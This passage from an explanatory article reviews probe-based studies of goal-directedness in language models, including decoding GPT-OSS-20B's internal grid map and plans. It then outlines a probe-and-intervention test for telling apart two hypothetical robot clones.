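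To extend this to language models, Xu and Rivera trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. One version learned from a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another learned from every token. A probe trained to tell the two apart could also do so for models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two.

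Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The probe detected how sparse a model's training signal had been, but the results don't show that a model trained on one token per text is more likely to pursue a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related objection, that researchers using such methods collect examples of supposedly goal-directed systems and hope the probe generalizes from them. All four corridor clones learned from every step of the recordings, so a probe for sparse training would have no basis for distinguishing A from D.

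Another approach is to decode a model's internal representation of its situation and check whether its actions make sense given that representation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, but larger grids and more walls led to more mistakes.

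Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was right for about 70% of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls. They then calculated the best moves on the decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one.

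They conclude that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That would make the model similar to clone D, which misreads its lane. However, some wrong moves would look right on almost any faulty map. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so if the decoded goal lay in a random direction, about half the wrong moves would look right on the decoded map by chance. The observed share was well above half in grids with few walls (82.4% and 88.4%), but only 37.4% in the most maze-like grids. The probe may also have introduced some of the errors in the decoded map.

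The researchers could also decode part of the model's plan. After the model had reasoned but before it moved, a probe predicted its next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A probe applied to activity from before the reasoning predicted all of the next five actions correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in another square. The replacement changed the model's choice of action only when they made it in all layers at once and at certain points in the text. They say they haven't yet established causal links between the decoded information and the behavior.

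A similar method could help to separate A from D without moving the charger during the final test.

1. Keep the robot in the middle lane, where D reads its lane correctly. Move the charger from lane to lane, and train a probe to tell from the internal activity whether the charger is to the left, ahead or to the right.
2. Put the charger back in the middle lane, push the robot into the left lane, and apply the probe. In D it should read "ahead", which explains why D drives forward. In A it may read "right", if the camera image leaves a trace in the network, or nothing consistent.
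3. Change the activity to the pattern for "right". D should steer right, and A should drive on.
4. Repeat the change with a box in the neighboring cell to the right. If D's route-finding accounts for obstacles, D should pass the box before turning.

The last step checks that the change gave the robot information rather than triggering an action. If the change had only triggered a right turn, the robot would steer into the box.

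Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the change in step 3 makes 80% of clones like D steer right, but only 5% of clones like A. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, a right turn raises the probability that the clone is like D to 94%, and driving on raises the probability that it is like A to 83%. But if the change works on only 20% of clones like D, driving on raises the probability that the clone is like A to just 54%, the same as the original failure in the unseen lane did.
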